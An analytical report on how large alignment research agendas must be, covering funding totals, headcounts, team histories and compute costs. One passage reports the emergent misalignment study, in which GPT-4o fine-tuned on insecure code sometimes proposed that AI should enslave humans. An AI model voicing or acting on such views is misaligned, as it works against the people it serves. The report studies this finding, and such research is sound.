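# Minimum Viable Scale for Alignment Research Agendas on a Small Budget

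## What an agenda must produce, and how large the budgets are

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems do what the people who build and use them want, even in situations nobody foresaw. The problem arises because developers train modern AI models on examples and feedback rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and what a model learns may differ from what they meant to teach. Alignment researchers study that gap and try to close it. Some work on interpretability, which means looking inside models to find out what produces an answer. Others work on AI control, which means checks and restrictions that should hold even if a model works against its operators. Others develop ways for people to judge work too difficult for them to check directly. A smaller group proves theorems about idealised agents.

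Most of this work is organised into agendas, each a connected series of research projects that share one account of the alignment problem and how to make progress on it. An organisation may pursue several agendas, or share one with other organisations. An agenda must produce a result, meaning a finding others can use: a method, a theorem, a measured effect, or convincing evidence that an approach fails. Working code may also count, and a published paper counts only if others can build on it.

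Agendas need people, computing power ("compute") and support such as a legal home, payroll and security. The minimum viable scale of an agenda is the smallest sustained combination of these that gives it a real chance of a result. The combination must be sustained because six people working for three months can rarely do what three people do in two years. The most efficient scale, which yields the most expected results per dollar, is larger than the minimum.

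### One agenda at several sizes

Suppose a group wants to build a lie detector for language models. The detector is a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and flags answers the model represents as false. All numbers here are invented. Over two years, the group must pay $400,000 in fixed costs, regardless of its size and before it gets any result, plus $500,000 per researcher for salary and compute. It will produce at most one result, so the chance of a result equals the expected number of results.

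| Researchers | Cost over two years | Chance of a result | Percentage points per $1m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.9m | 2% | 2.2 |
| 2 | $1.4m | 10% | 7.1 |
| 3 | $1.9m | 20% | 10.5 |
| 4 | $2.4m | 32% | 13.3 |
| 6 | $3.4m | 51% | 15.0 |
| 8 | $4.4m | 60% | 13.6 |
| 12 | $6.4m | 70% | 10.9 |

A single researcher would have to collect the data, train the probes, keep the machines running and catch their own mistakes, and would almost certainly run out of time. If a funder regards one chance in five as a real chance, the minimum viable scale is three researchers and $1.9 million. The return per dollar is still rising at that point, because a larger group spreads the fixed cost over more people and each newcomer brings a skill the others lack. The return peaks at six researchers and $3.4 million. After that, each newcomer adds less per dollar than the existing group does.

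Let *p*(*c*) be the chance of a result at total cost *c*. The minimum viable scale is the smallest *c* for which *p*(*c*) reaches some bar, here 20%. The most efficient scale is the *c* that maximises *p*(*c*)/*c*. The bar is a judgement. A funder who insisted on 60% would need eight researchers, more than the efficient number, though few people would call that a minimum. With any bar below 51%, the efficient scale is larger than the minimum. A funder who treats the minimum as the target then pays the fixed cost for each of several groups that are too small to make good use of it.

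### The threshold depends on the result

All these figures depend on the kind of result the group wants. A first demonstration might show that a probe detects one kind of false statement in one open-weight model. Two or three people with rented compute could plausibly do this within a year.

Getting other researchers to adopt the probe takes more work. The group would have to test it on several models and many kinds of falsehood, compare it with rival methods, and release code that runs on other people's machines and keeps working after software updates. Much of this is engineering and maintenance, which a team of two tends to neglect because new experiments are more interesting.

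Using the probe on a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, requires even more. Developers usually keep the internals of these models private, so the group needs a developer's cooperation and good enough security to get it. Someone also has to make the probe efficient enough to run on millions of conversations and retest it on every new model, perhaps several times a year. An outside group may be unable to arrange this on any budget. In that case, it can realistically aim to produce a method that a developer's own staff will adopt.

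Actual budgets vary just as widely. *Regranting in 2026* (2026), a fundraising appeal by the online grant platform Manifund, gives the example of Timaeus, an interpretability group that started in August 2023 with $143,000. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, a new alignment organisation under Geoffrey Irving that has a grant of $160 million, more than a thousand times as much. Manifund chose a success story to raise money, and Resolution will do far more than continue Timaeus's agenda. The ratio therefore compares one group's initial funding with the funding of a large research programme, and doesn't show what any particular method costs.

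### Why some failures count as results

Convincing evidence that an approach fails is a result because other people can act on it. If the evidence shows that the lie detector cannot work, groups planning to build one can spend their time elsewhere, and a developer relying on one knows to look for another safeguard.

Convincing evidence has to rule out more ordinary explanations. The probe may have failed because the data were poor, the model was too small or the code had a bug. A careful team would vary the data and the model, and run the same code on something that probes are known to detect, to confirm that the setup works. These checks can cost more than a first success, since one working case is enough to show that something is possible.

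A failed attempt is stronger evidence against an idea when the attempt was thorough. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that a working probe is possible. If one exists, a thorough attempt would find it 90% of the time and a thin attempt 10% of the time, and neither ever reports a false success. When the thorough attempt fails, the probability that a working probe exists drops to about 9% (0.05 divided by 0.55). When the thin attempt fails, the probability drops only to about 47% (0.45 divided by 0.95), so the money and the researcher's year spent on it have barely changed the estimate.

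It may even leave them worse off if others hear only that someone tried the idea and it did not work. A funder who underfunds many agendas can see many of them fail this way and conclude that the ideas were bad, when the grants were too small to test them.

### The money in late 2026

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the clearest yearly figures from any single funder. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz and is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, which includes alignment. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training, events and the like) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion for the year. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of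 2025.

These figures are commitments, which grantees may spend over several years. For instance, Coefficient Giving has promised more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a laboratory known for its work on AI control. Some of the money also goes to security and fieldbuilding, so the amount that reaches alignment research within the year is well below the headline total.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) has the fullest list of the other main funders. Its entries as of 1 November 2026 are below, and many are best guesses from public information.

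| Funder | 2025, $m | Expected 2026, $m | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | See above |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Adviser to major donors, with funds of its own |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Swiss nonprofit |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | Pooled fund based in the UK and Sweden |
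| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Grant rounds with money from Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Joint grant rounds for several donors, new in 2026 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about 15 | 40 | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Training organisation that also makes fast grants |
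| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about 10 | Grant programme of a Berlin foundation |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Open platform for public proposals |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund |

The columns add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals count some money twice because some of these funders give to or through one another. Manifund's figure of $409 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025 is the sum of the public grant lists of two whole funds. It differs in coverage from the $351 million that Coefficient Giving reports for its technical, security and fieldbuilding work.

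The figures in the 2026 column are also uncertain, and some cover more than alignment research. The OpenAI Foundation spoke in June of finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of them. The programme also covers biological defence, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Longview's $200 million is a target from hiring materials that it has since taken down. Macroscopic plans to give "up to" $100 million, and its interests include AI misuse and the welfare of AI systems. No published total covers only alignment research in the narrow sense, but an estimate of the money available for it should start well below $1.85 billion.

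The table omits several other sources of money. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as national institutes in Britain, Canada, Australia and elsewhere entered the field, and investors put about $268 million of venture capital into safety startups. Nvidia has promised British researchers compute worth $250 million over five years for work on the safety and security of AI agents. AI companies also pay for their own safety teams. Manifund's *Trace* database is the broadest attempt to track all this funding, and by November 2026 it covered $3.5 billion across more than 4,900 grants. Software assigned most of its subject labels, and Manifund guesses the amounts for funders that do not report their donations.

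The growth is very large, even allowing for large errors. Estimates put total AI safety spending at about $9 million for 2017.

### The people

Headcounts are even rougher. They are usually given in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person working full time or several part-timers whose hours add up to the same amount. A September 2025 estimate put the field at about 600 FTEs in technical AI safety and 500 in policy, governance and other non-technical work.

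The staff estimates come from one person, who searched for organisations, partly with an AI research tool, and then guessed how many people at each worked on safety from its team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications. One version of the technical list gives 604 FTEs at 67 active organisations. Another gives 620 at 68, but it lists one organisation twice.

Readers of the estimate gave several reasons to think it is too low. It covers only people at organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, so it misses academics who do the same research under another name. It includes few Chinese groups. It lists 10 FTEs at one Berkeley centre, where a member counted about 18 technical FTEs. The figures for the large companies also look low, at 40 for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind and 15 for OpenAI, and they don't account for staff who work on safety some of the time.

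One reader noticed that successive versions kept revising earlier years upwards, and suggested that the true figure might be 50 to 100% higher than the present count, or between 900 and 1,200. This argument is weaker than the others because the 2025 version gave every organisation its present size in every year since its founding, which alone inflates the early years. The same assumption also makes the estimated growth rate of 21% a year too low. At 21%, the count would have reached roughly 730 to 750 by September 2026.

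The money has grown much faster than that. The table's 2025 total is about half a million dollars for each of the 1,100 technical and non-technical people in the count, and the 2026 total is more than three times as large. This per-person figure is rough, because companies and governments pay many of these people, and philanthropists also fund compute and multi-year plans. Still, it fits the view at Coefficient Giving that there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

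### In what sense the budgets are small

The field expects well over a billion dollars in a year, which is respectable for an academic subject but tiny next to the spending of the companies whose products it studies. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports from the company's stock-market filing that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had operating expenses of $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $190 million a day. At that rate, Coefficient Giving's billion would last between five and six days, and all the money in the table would last less than ten. Anthropic's expenses include its own safety research and $2 billion in non-cash charges for an employee donation scheme, but leaving out the donation charges adds only about a day. An agenda whose experiments require training a frontier model is therefore too expensive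 for philanthropy, and has to be pursued inside a company or with resources borrowed from one.

Budgets are also small relative to the number of agendas that need funding. Divided evenly among 67 technical organisations, $1.85 billion would be almost $28 million each, but much of the money goes to other kinds of work, and a few recipients take a large part of the rest. When grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, offered $1 million in 2026, it received 581 applications. According to Manifund, reviewers endorsed 91, and the money went to 33 projects. An even split among all the applicants would have given each about $1,700. That would have been an extreme case of thin spread, the division of a budget among so many agendas that some or all fall below minimum viable scale.

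The constraint matters most for a single small funder. Coefficient Giving says it is limited mainly by staff time, so its difficulty is finding and judging enough good work, whereas a smaller fund runs out of money first. The research organisation FAR.AI secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), and five of the thirteen funders in the table expect to give less than that to all their grantees combined in 2026. The smallest of them, the Transformative AI Fund, expects to give about $4 million. If it gave that much every year and paid for nothing else, it could support two groups of six researchers like the hypothetical one, or four groups of three.

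## How many researchers alignment agendas have needed

Whether a group of three can produce anything depends on who is in it. Every agenda needs someone who has the central idea and the judgment to steer it, which mostly means choosing the next problem and noticing early when a line of work is failing. This person must spend most of their working week on the agenda from the first day. Resolution's founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and they think people acquire this kind of judgment slowly, through long experience and close mentoring.

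An agenda next needs a collaborator who understands the work well enough to find mistakes in it. An experimental group can manage without one for a few months, because some bad ideas fail visibly when the code runs. Theorists get no such warning, and a slightly wrong definition can lead to years of correct but useless theorems. Outsiders seldom provide this checking. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a yearly catalogue of research agendas, describes technical critiques as fairly rare and lists the same single critic for two quite different theoretical agendas. A small group can do some of the checking itself cheaply. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theory group that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, mostly worked on problems alone but checked in often with an advisor.

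An agenda needs engineers when its experiments become too large for researchers to run alongside their other work. Timaeus reached that point in 2024, when it applied a method that had worked on toy models to models with billions of parameters. The team had to spread the computation over many processors, keep memory use down and find good settings without trying every combination. Timaeus then advertised for research engineers alongside research scientists and a research lead, at salaries of $70,000 to $140,000.

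AI now does part of this job. Resolution's founders wrote in 2026 that coding agents had made automated experiments feasible, and ARC, whose researchers already use AI extensively, is looking for an automation lead to build better tools. As a result, a small group probably needs fewer engineers. It depends more on whoever directs the research, since someone has to decide which of many easy-to-run experiments are worthwhile and which apparent successes are real. Resolution's founders thought the best human researchers were still much better than the models at this.

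Junior researchers are useful once somebody has divided the problem into pieces a newcomer can work on and has time to review the results. MATS, a training programme that pairs junior researchers with mentors, gives some idea of how many juniors one senior person will take. Its 87 prospective mentors for Winter 2025 asked for 223 places, or about two and a half each. Many mentors have other full-time work, so a founder without other work might manage more. Still, a group with one experienced researcher probably shouldn't plan to take on five beginners at once.

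### Estimates for 63 agendas

Arb Research also guessed how many people work on each agenda. Sixty-three entries have a figure, usually a range such as 10–50. The table groups them by the top of the range, with entries marked "100+" in the highest band.

| Estimated FTEs, top of range | Agendas | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 18 | 29% |
| 11 to 50 | 27 | 43% |
| 51 to 100 | 13 | 21% |
| More than 100 | 5 | 8% |

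These are rough estimates. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information and do not consider themselves specialists in most of the subjects. Their estimate for AI control ranges from 5 to 50. Two of the interpretability entries have the same names and estimates, and a reader found that an early version of another entry listed three papers under titles that did not exist.

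The share of very small agendas also depends on which end of each size range is used to sort them. At the low end, 42 of the 63 agendas have ten people or fewer, so the share could be anywhere from 29% to 67%. The low ends alone add up to about 1,140 people, nearly twice the roughly 600 technical FTEs in the September 2025 headcount. Some of the difference must be double counting, because Arb Research lists many people under several agendas, and some may be academics whom the headcount missed.

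Even allowing for these errors, theoretical agendas are clearly small. All eight that have a figure are in the lowest band, along with four of the agendas on interactions among many AI systems and people. The large agendas are in testing, safeguards and interpretability, where people run experiments on large models. The 18 agendas in the lowest band have between 48 and 157 people in total.

The table can't give a minimum viable scale. Many of these agendas span several organisations, so a figure of 30 may mean five separate teams. A small agenda may be small because it needs few people, or because nobody would fund more, and an understaffed agenda can continue for years.

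### What particular teams produced

Team histories come closer to an answer because they show how many people produced a given output. The table below compares ARC and Timaeus with three other cases. The learning-theoretic agenda is a small project in mathematical theory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley was for many years the best-known organisation working on alignment theory. The emergent misalignment paper of 2025 reported that training a model on one narrow bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general.

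| Case | Researchers | Period | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | Year to November 2025 | Six papers and posts on the mathematics of agents |
| ARC | 2, later 5 | 2021 to 2025 | An influential problem statement, then a more exact research goal |
| Timaeus | 4, later 8 | October 2023 to early 2025 | A way to measure structure in large models |
| MIRI | More than 10 at its largest | 2013 to 2024 | A theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty, and a second programme that failed |
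| Emergent misalignment paper | 8 authors | Published February 2025 | A measured effect that many others followed up |

The smallest agendas consist of one or two people doing mathematics. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which Arb Research credits with three FTEs, aims to develop a theory of what it means for two agents to be aligned. One of its 2025 papers, by Kosoy and Alexander Appel, proves bounds on how badly a decision-maker can do when its model of the world is incomplete. Sam Eisenstat is the sole author of *Condensation*, which presents a theory of how concepts form. A new agent foundations team at Resolution plans to build on that theory in one of its first projects.

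One person can therefore produce mathematics that others use, which counts as a result here. It is much harder to say whether that mathematics will ever help with an actual AI system. The member of the Resolution team who announced its plans thinks the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and is joining partly to find out whether AI can speed it up.

ARC began almost as small. In early 2022 it had two research staff, Christiano and Mark Xu, and had just published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report on how to get a model to reveal what it knows when humans cannot check the answer. The report stated the problem clearly enough for others to work on, though it did not solve it. Arb Research estimates that 20 to 40 people were working on the problem in 2025.

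By August 2025 ARC had five full-time researchers, four collaborators and three operations staff. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, Eric Neyman describes the progress of 2025 as the fastest since 2022 and mainly credits a more specific goal, which is to predict a neural network's outputs by analysing how it works, at least as well as one could by running it on random inputs. The group had grown only slightly, so the clearer goal probably mattered more than the hiring. It also produced what ARC's Mike Winer calls a "host of concrete technical problems", which new recruits need.

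Christiano returned as executive director in 2026, and ARC now expects to grow rapidly. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. If the approach is wrong, he thinks ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. Two to five researchers needed about five years to bring the agenda to the point where it could fail clearly.

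Timaeus started differently because much of its theory already existed. It works on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that relates how a model learns to the geometry of its loss landscape, or how its errors change with its parameters. The open question, as Timaeus put it after four months, was whether anyone could measure the theory's central quantities in realistic models. A team of four set out to answer this with $145,000, about $36,000 per person.

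By early 2025, Timaeus had eight people, about $2.5 million in funding for the year and encouraging results. Its researchers had shown that small language models learn in distinct stages, some of which do not show up in the error rate, and had gotten their main measurement to work on models with billions of parameters. They had not yet shown that any of this makes a model safer. The eight people do not include collaborators at the University of Melbourne, where Daniel Murfet, Timaeus's research director, was a mathematician when the organization began.

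When donors only partly funded one of its proposals, Timaeus skipped ahead to the last project on the list, a test of whether a model has understood a task or memorised it. Progress elsewhere had also made that project more attractive, so this is weak evidence that the funding shortfall did harm. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the group joined alignment researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute to form the organisation that became Resolution. Its founders had concluded that small non-profits struggle to do the engineering that work on frontier models requires.

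From 2013, MIRI concentrated on mathematical problems about idealised agents. Its best-known result, published by five authors in 2016, is logical induction, an algorithm that assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. In 2017 MIRI began a second, mostly private line of research and hired engineers for it. By the end of 2020 its leaders had decided that this line had largely failed. In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research, and its agent foundations researchers left later that year.

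MIRI had more researchers than ARC or Timaeus and kept going for longer, so a lack of scale is a poor explanation for the failure of its second programme. Its leaders said they had come to think that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. MIRI kept the programme secret, so outsiders could learn almost nothing from its failure, which barely counts as a result even though MIRI spent years on the work.

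The emergent misalignment paper is the best recent example of a small team with a large effect. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and six co-authors further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 coding examples. In each one, the assistant supplied code with a security hole and did not warn the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including proposals that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

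Another version, trained on the same insecure code but with requests explaining that it was for a computer security class, answered almost normally. This suggests that the apparent intent behind the code matters. The 20% figure depends on the choice of questions, and the rate was lower on a broader set.

Other researchers took up emergent misalignment at once. Arb Research lists 17 outputs on it for the year, including a paper from OpenAI and a low-cost study by two authors, and estimates that 10 to 50 FTEs work on the agenda. The author count of eight misrepresents the work behind the original finding. It is too high because several of the eight worked elsewhere and gave the project only part of their time. But it also leaves out the work on an earlier project about whether models can describe their own habits, which the team was following up when it came across the effect.

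### What these cases leave out

These are all teams that people remember, which can distort the picture. For example, if 40 groups of two and five groups of eight start work, and three of the small groups and two of the large ones succeed, a list of the successes will include more small groups than large ones. A reader may conclude that two people are enough, although 7.5% of the small groups succeeded, against 40% of the large ones. The large groups also did better per researcher, with two successes from 40 people against three from 80.

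It is unknown how many agendas have failed. Arb Research tries to track work that did not succeed, but its list of inactive efforts has only two entries, and three more organisations had no public output that year. Even together, these five are implausibly few for a field with around 70 active agendas, most of them uncertain bets. Small groups that stop usually leave no trace in a catalogue of papers.

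Some people do write about their failures, and their accounts suggest that headcount is only one of several things that go wrong. In *Retrospective*, the founder of AISafety.com blames the startup's end on rapid advances in language models and the ordinary difficulties of startups. In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, the blogger rmoehn describes several years that began in 2016 with experiments on interrupting learning systems. During those years, rmoehn worked part-time to pay the bills, tried unsuccessfully to join alignment organisations and eventually received some money from Christiano to build a program. This was close to a one-person agenda with no collaborator, employer or steady funding, and very few people will have heard of it.

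Small teams also rely on the work of larger groups. Betley and colleagues needed a model that OpenAI had built and the service OpenAI offered customers for training it further. Timaeus needed decades of mathematics by other people. A funder doesn't have to pay for any of this, so an agenda's price should leave it out. But that price holds only while the tools remain available. If a developer closes its training service or withholds its best models, a few people may no longer be able to do a project they could have done a year earlier.

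The cases suggest that one or two people can produce theory and clear statements of problems, and that a team of four to eight can produce a method or a measured effect if the tools exist. They don't show how often teams of that size succeed, and in none of them did a group this small bring an alignment method into regular use on frontier models. Resolution's founders likewise say that no existing non-profit in alignment theory has yet changed how deep learning works at frontier scale.

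### When people run out before money

Experienced people may be harder to find than grants. Resolution's founders say a shortage of researchers experienced enough to join founding teams is one of the bottlenecks to spending the available money. They concede that they may worsen the shortage by recruiting from the same small pool. They want 40 to 80 FTEs within two years, which is 7 to 13% of the technical field as counted in September 2025. Their funder seems to share the worry, since about a third of the $160 million described in Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* is conditional on a combination of hiring success and compute needs.

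Many able beginners want to work on alignment. A programme of up to five weeks on the hardest parts of the problem received 298 applications, about half of them from people with PhDs. *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* reports that the programme went wrong in many ways, largely through fixable mistakes. The applicants lacked a well-run programme, and an experienced research leader is even harder to supply at short notice. Murfet gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, and few people have both the training and the willingness to do that.

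Funders can therefore spread researchers thinly across agendas even when every grant is generous. In the previous section's invented lie-detector example, a group of one researcher had a 2% chance of a result, a group of two had 10%, three had 20% and six had 51%. Suppose that only 12 suitable researchers exist and that separate lie-detector agendas succeed or fail independently.

| How the 12 researchers divide | Expected results |
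|---|---|
| 12 agendas of one | 0.24 |
| 6 agendas of two | 0.60 |
| 4 agendas of three | 0.80 |
| 2 agendas of six | 1.02 |
| 1 agenda of twelve | 0.70 |

A funder who offers each of the 12 their own organisation gets the result in the first row. Doubling every grant would not help much, because each researcher would still lack a colleague who can tell them the idea is wrong. The funder might do better to pay one researcher to join another's group, though this is a hard offer to make to someone who wants to lead.

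The same thing can happen without any new organisations, when a senior researcher agrees to advise several projects. Each project then lists an experienced leader who may give it only an afternoon a week, and the headcounts in a grant application will not show this. A funder can ask how many hours the named leader will give and what else that person has promised to do.

### Whether newcomers help

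Some people in the field think that training more researchers to make up for a shortage of experienced ones can backfire. Hard problems, they argue, usually yield to a few very good people with strong support, and adding thousands more may make things worse. Some leading researchers have complained that they spend their time on newcomers who lack context, and that their surroundings have become worse for thinking. A growing community also tends to settle on a consensus and discourage people from departing from it. Alignment has no measure of success as simple as whether a startup is making money, so a large group may drift towards publishing whatever is easy to count.

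Defenders of growth reply that ten thousand people need not work in one organisation. If they were spread over hundreds of small groups, each person would deal with about as many colleagues as before, and more groups would mean more attempts at a new idea. Defenders also doubt that growth caused the shortage of new agendas that critics complained of. The first people to enter a field may be unusually talented, and newcomers may defer too readily to established researchers or join an existing agenda because one is available.

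This argument dates from a time when the field had perhaps 150 researchers, and later evidence is mixed. Emergent misalignment is a new agenda that appeared in a much larger field, which counts against the idea that growth stops people from finding new directions. But Resolution's founders believe that safety research inside AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. The critics predicted this conformity, although pressure from employers could produce it in a field of any size.

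A new researcher who arrives with a workable idea and needs only a salary and a colleague takes up little of the senior researchers' time, but one who needs daily guidance takes time from the person steering the agenda, who may supply most of the judgment in a group of three. Resolution does not currently plan to hire people who need that much mentoring, and its founders recognise that this could leave early-career researchers with fewer opportunities. They have asked for ideas on how the field could create posts, similar to postdoctoral fellowships, for younger researchers who already have their own agendas.

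## How much compute different kinds of alignment research use

Depending on the agenda, a researcher pursuing their own alignment work may need only a salary and a colleague, or more computing power than any philanthropist can buy. Researchers usually measure compute in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one hour of work by a graphics processor, the kind of chip that trains and runs AI models. When researchers use a company's model over the internet, they pay instead for the amount of text it reads and writes.

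### From pen and paper to a frontier training run

Pen-and-paper theory needs almost no compute. The proofs in Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation*, a 2025 theory of how concepts form, required no GPU-hours, though a theorist today may pay for an AI assistant. Theory about how training works needs more compute, because someone has to test it. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) derives equations for what happens when developers train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For one common method, the equations predict that the gap between the two answers keeps growing if the labels are correct, but settles at a fixed size if some are wrong. Testing such predictions took training runs on five families of models, some with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

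Experiments through paid model access are the next cheapest. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to look for ways to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model access, so five agents working on one problem for the full 48 hours allowed would cost about $960.

Anyone with a few GPUs can fine-tune an open-weight model, which means further training a model whose parameters the developer has published. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) restored safe behaviour in models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that had lost some of it while learning to reason. Every experiment ran on two Nvidia H100 GPUs. Running both around the clock for a month would use about 1,460 GPU-hours. The team saved compute by training only a small set of added parameters and by having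 each model write its training examples once, before training. On the smallest model, this took about a seventh as long as a standard method in which the model keeps writing new answers throughout training.

Interpretability work on large models needs more compute, because researchers have to run the model many times and often train a second model on its internal activity. Timaeus, which takes measurements on such models, provides a rough upper bound on compute spending. If its eight people in early 2025 all earned salaries in the range it advertised, their pay came to between $0.6 million and $1.1 million of that year's $2.5 million, leaving at most $1.9 million for compute and everything else.

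The experiments that use the most compute change a frontier training run, or start from a frontier model that its developer has not finished training. In one, Chen and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data over about 60 hours. The best set had about 2,400 examples, and training on it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score. The version Anthropic released closed 72%. The experiment was affordable only because Anthropic had already paid for the training run that produced the early version.

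### What 800 GPU-hours cost

In the main experiments by Chen and colleagues, the agents proposed 1,601 training methods, and each was used to train a small model for about half an hour on one H200, a newer processor than the H100. The training took about 800 GPU-hours in total. Rental prices vary with the provider and the length of the contract, but at a round figure of $5 an hour, the training would cost about $4,000.

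The agents themselves cost more. Ten problems with five agents each, at no more than 48 hours per agent, take up to 2,400 agent-hours, or $9,600 at $4 an hour. This brings the total to at most $13,600, or $17,600 at twice the rental price. These totals exclude the cost of scoring the trained models and of the additional agents that searched the literature and checked code.

In the invented lie-detector example, one researcher costs $500,000 over two years. A search on this scale would add less than 3% to that, so an agenda that fine-tunes small models will normally run short of staff long before compute. This may not hold for a group that wants to train its own tools on much larger models.

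### Why a paper's compute figure is usually too low

The ten winning methods in this study needed about five GPU-hours of training in total, but finding them took 800. A conventional paper might report only the compute the winners used, and a reader who budgeted from it would underestimate the compute needed for the search by a factor of 160.

Most research takes more work than the published results show. A team runs small pilots, repeats a week's work after finding a bug, and tries a dozen settings before one succeeds. Wen, Qiu and colleagues point out in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that researchers typically publish only the last successful version. They see it as one advantage of automated research that agents record every failed attempt by default.

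Even the figure of 800 hours apparently leaves out the paper's other experiments, since the counts for the ten main searches alone add up to roughly 1,600 methods. The other experiments include 60 runs that tested whether human ideas help, and two week-long searches, with 12 agents each, on models of 32 and 72 billion parameters. If each of the 24 agents had kept one GPU busy all week, those two searches would have used about 4,000 GPU-hours, five times as much as the main experiments. A 72-billion-parameter model would normally need several GPUs at once.

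A funder should therefore ask applicants how much compute their whole last project used, including the abandoned parts. Cloud bills are a better guide to this than a paper's methods section.

### Questions that money cannot open

More compute does not help a group that lacks access to the right model. Anyone can pay to query most released frontier models, and developers let customers fine-tune some of them. But very few outsiders have the permission and security needed to read a closed model's internal activity, work on a version from before its safety training, or change how the developer trains the next one.

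Some questions arise only with the strongest models. A problem may be new in them, or so minor in weaker models that nobody built a test for it. Chen and colleagues also expect some failures to appear only when an agent works on a task for days, so observing them reliably takes many long runs. A group with only a small open-weight model could not study such a failure, however many processors it had, because its model would not have it.

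Researchers sometimes get access by joining the developer for a while. Both of the Anthropic projects described here came partly out of its fellows programme, in which early-career researchers worked with Anthropic staff. The researchers had to commit their time, and Anthropic had a say in what they worked on.

### Which small-model findings carried over

Whether a group needs a frontier model depends on how well findings from small models transfer to larger ones. The most encouraging evidence again comes from Chen and colleagues, who applied a leading method for each of the ten problems to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, often from a different family. The improvement held for all ten on a test the agents had never seen. The larger models still had only 4 to 14 billion parameters, so this shows transfer only from very small models to small ones.

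Wen and colleagues had a method that worked well on a 4-billion-parameter model, so they tried it with Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems. The score rose by half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they set it up badly, because the method relied on a signal from the large model that was weak on the new data, and they tried only one way of extracting it.

Transfer can fail even between much more similar models. Lee and colleagues compared their method with several older ones on models of the same family. Their combined score averages three rates of harmful answers and the rate of refusing harmless requests, so lower is better. SafeChain trains a model on safe answers with written-out reasoning from a larger model, and DirectRefusal trains it to refuse without reasoning first.

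| Model size | No safety tuning | SafeChain | DirectRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 48.2 | 45.3 | 43.9 |
| 1.7 billion | 35.3 | 37.6 | 35.4 |
| 4 billion | 22.6 | 31.6 | 26.1 |

Both older methods helped the smallest model and harmed the largest. A team that could afford to test only the 0.6-billion-parameter model would have recommended either one. The new method did much better at the two smaller sizes, cutting the score to 29.7 and 17.4.

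Failures on small models can also mislead. In Wen and colleagues' project, ideas that relied on reinforcement learning, or on a model learning from examples in its prompt, mostly failed because the small models weren't capable enough. Those ideas might work on stronger models. A negative result on a small model is convincing only for models of roughly that size, unless the team can explain why size should not matter.

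A group on a small budget can reasonably develop a method on small models, but it should set aside money to repeat the main experiment at two or three larger sizes. If the effect shrinks or reverses as the models get larger, the group can tell, without testing a frontier model, that the method may not work on one.

### Replacing labour with compute

AI research agents let a group buy some of its labour by the hour. In 2026, Wen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far this can go by giving nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents an open problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model must be trained with only a weaker model as its teacher. Humans would face a similar problem when supervising an AI more capable than themselves.

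A method's score is the share of the accuracy gap it recovers between the weak teacher and the strong model trained on correct answers. For example, if the weak teacher gets 60% of answers right and the strong model would get 80% after training on correct answers, a method that brings the strong model to 70% scores 0.5. The agents worked in separate computing environments, shared a forum and code store, and sent their predictions to a scoring program that held the correct answers.

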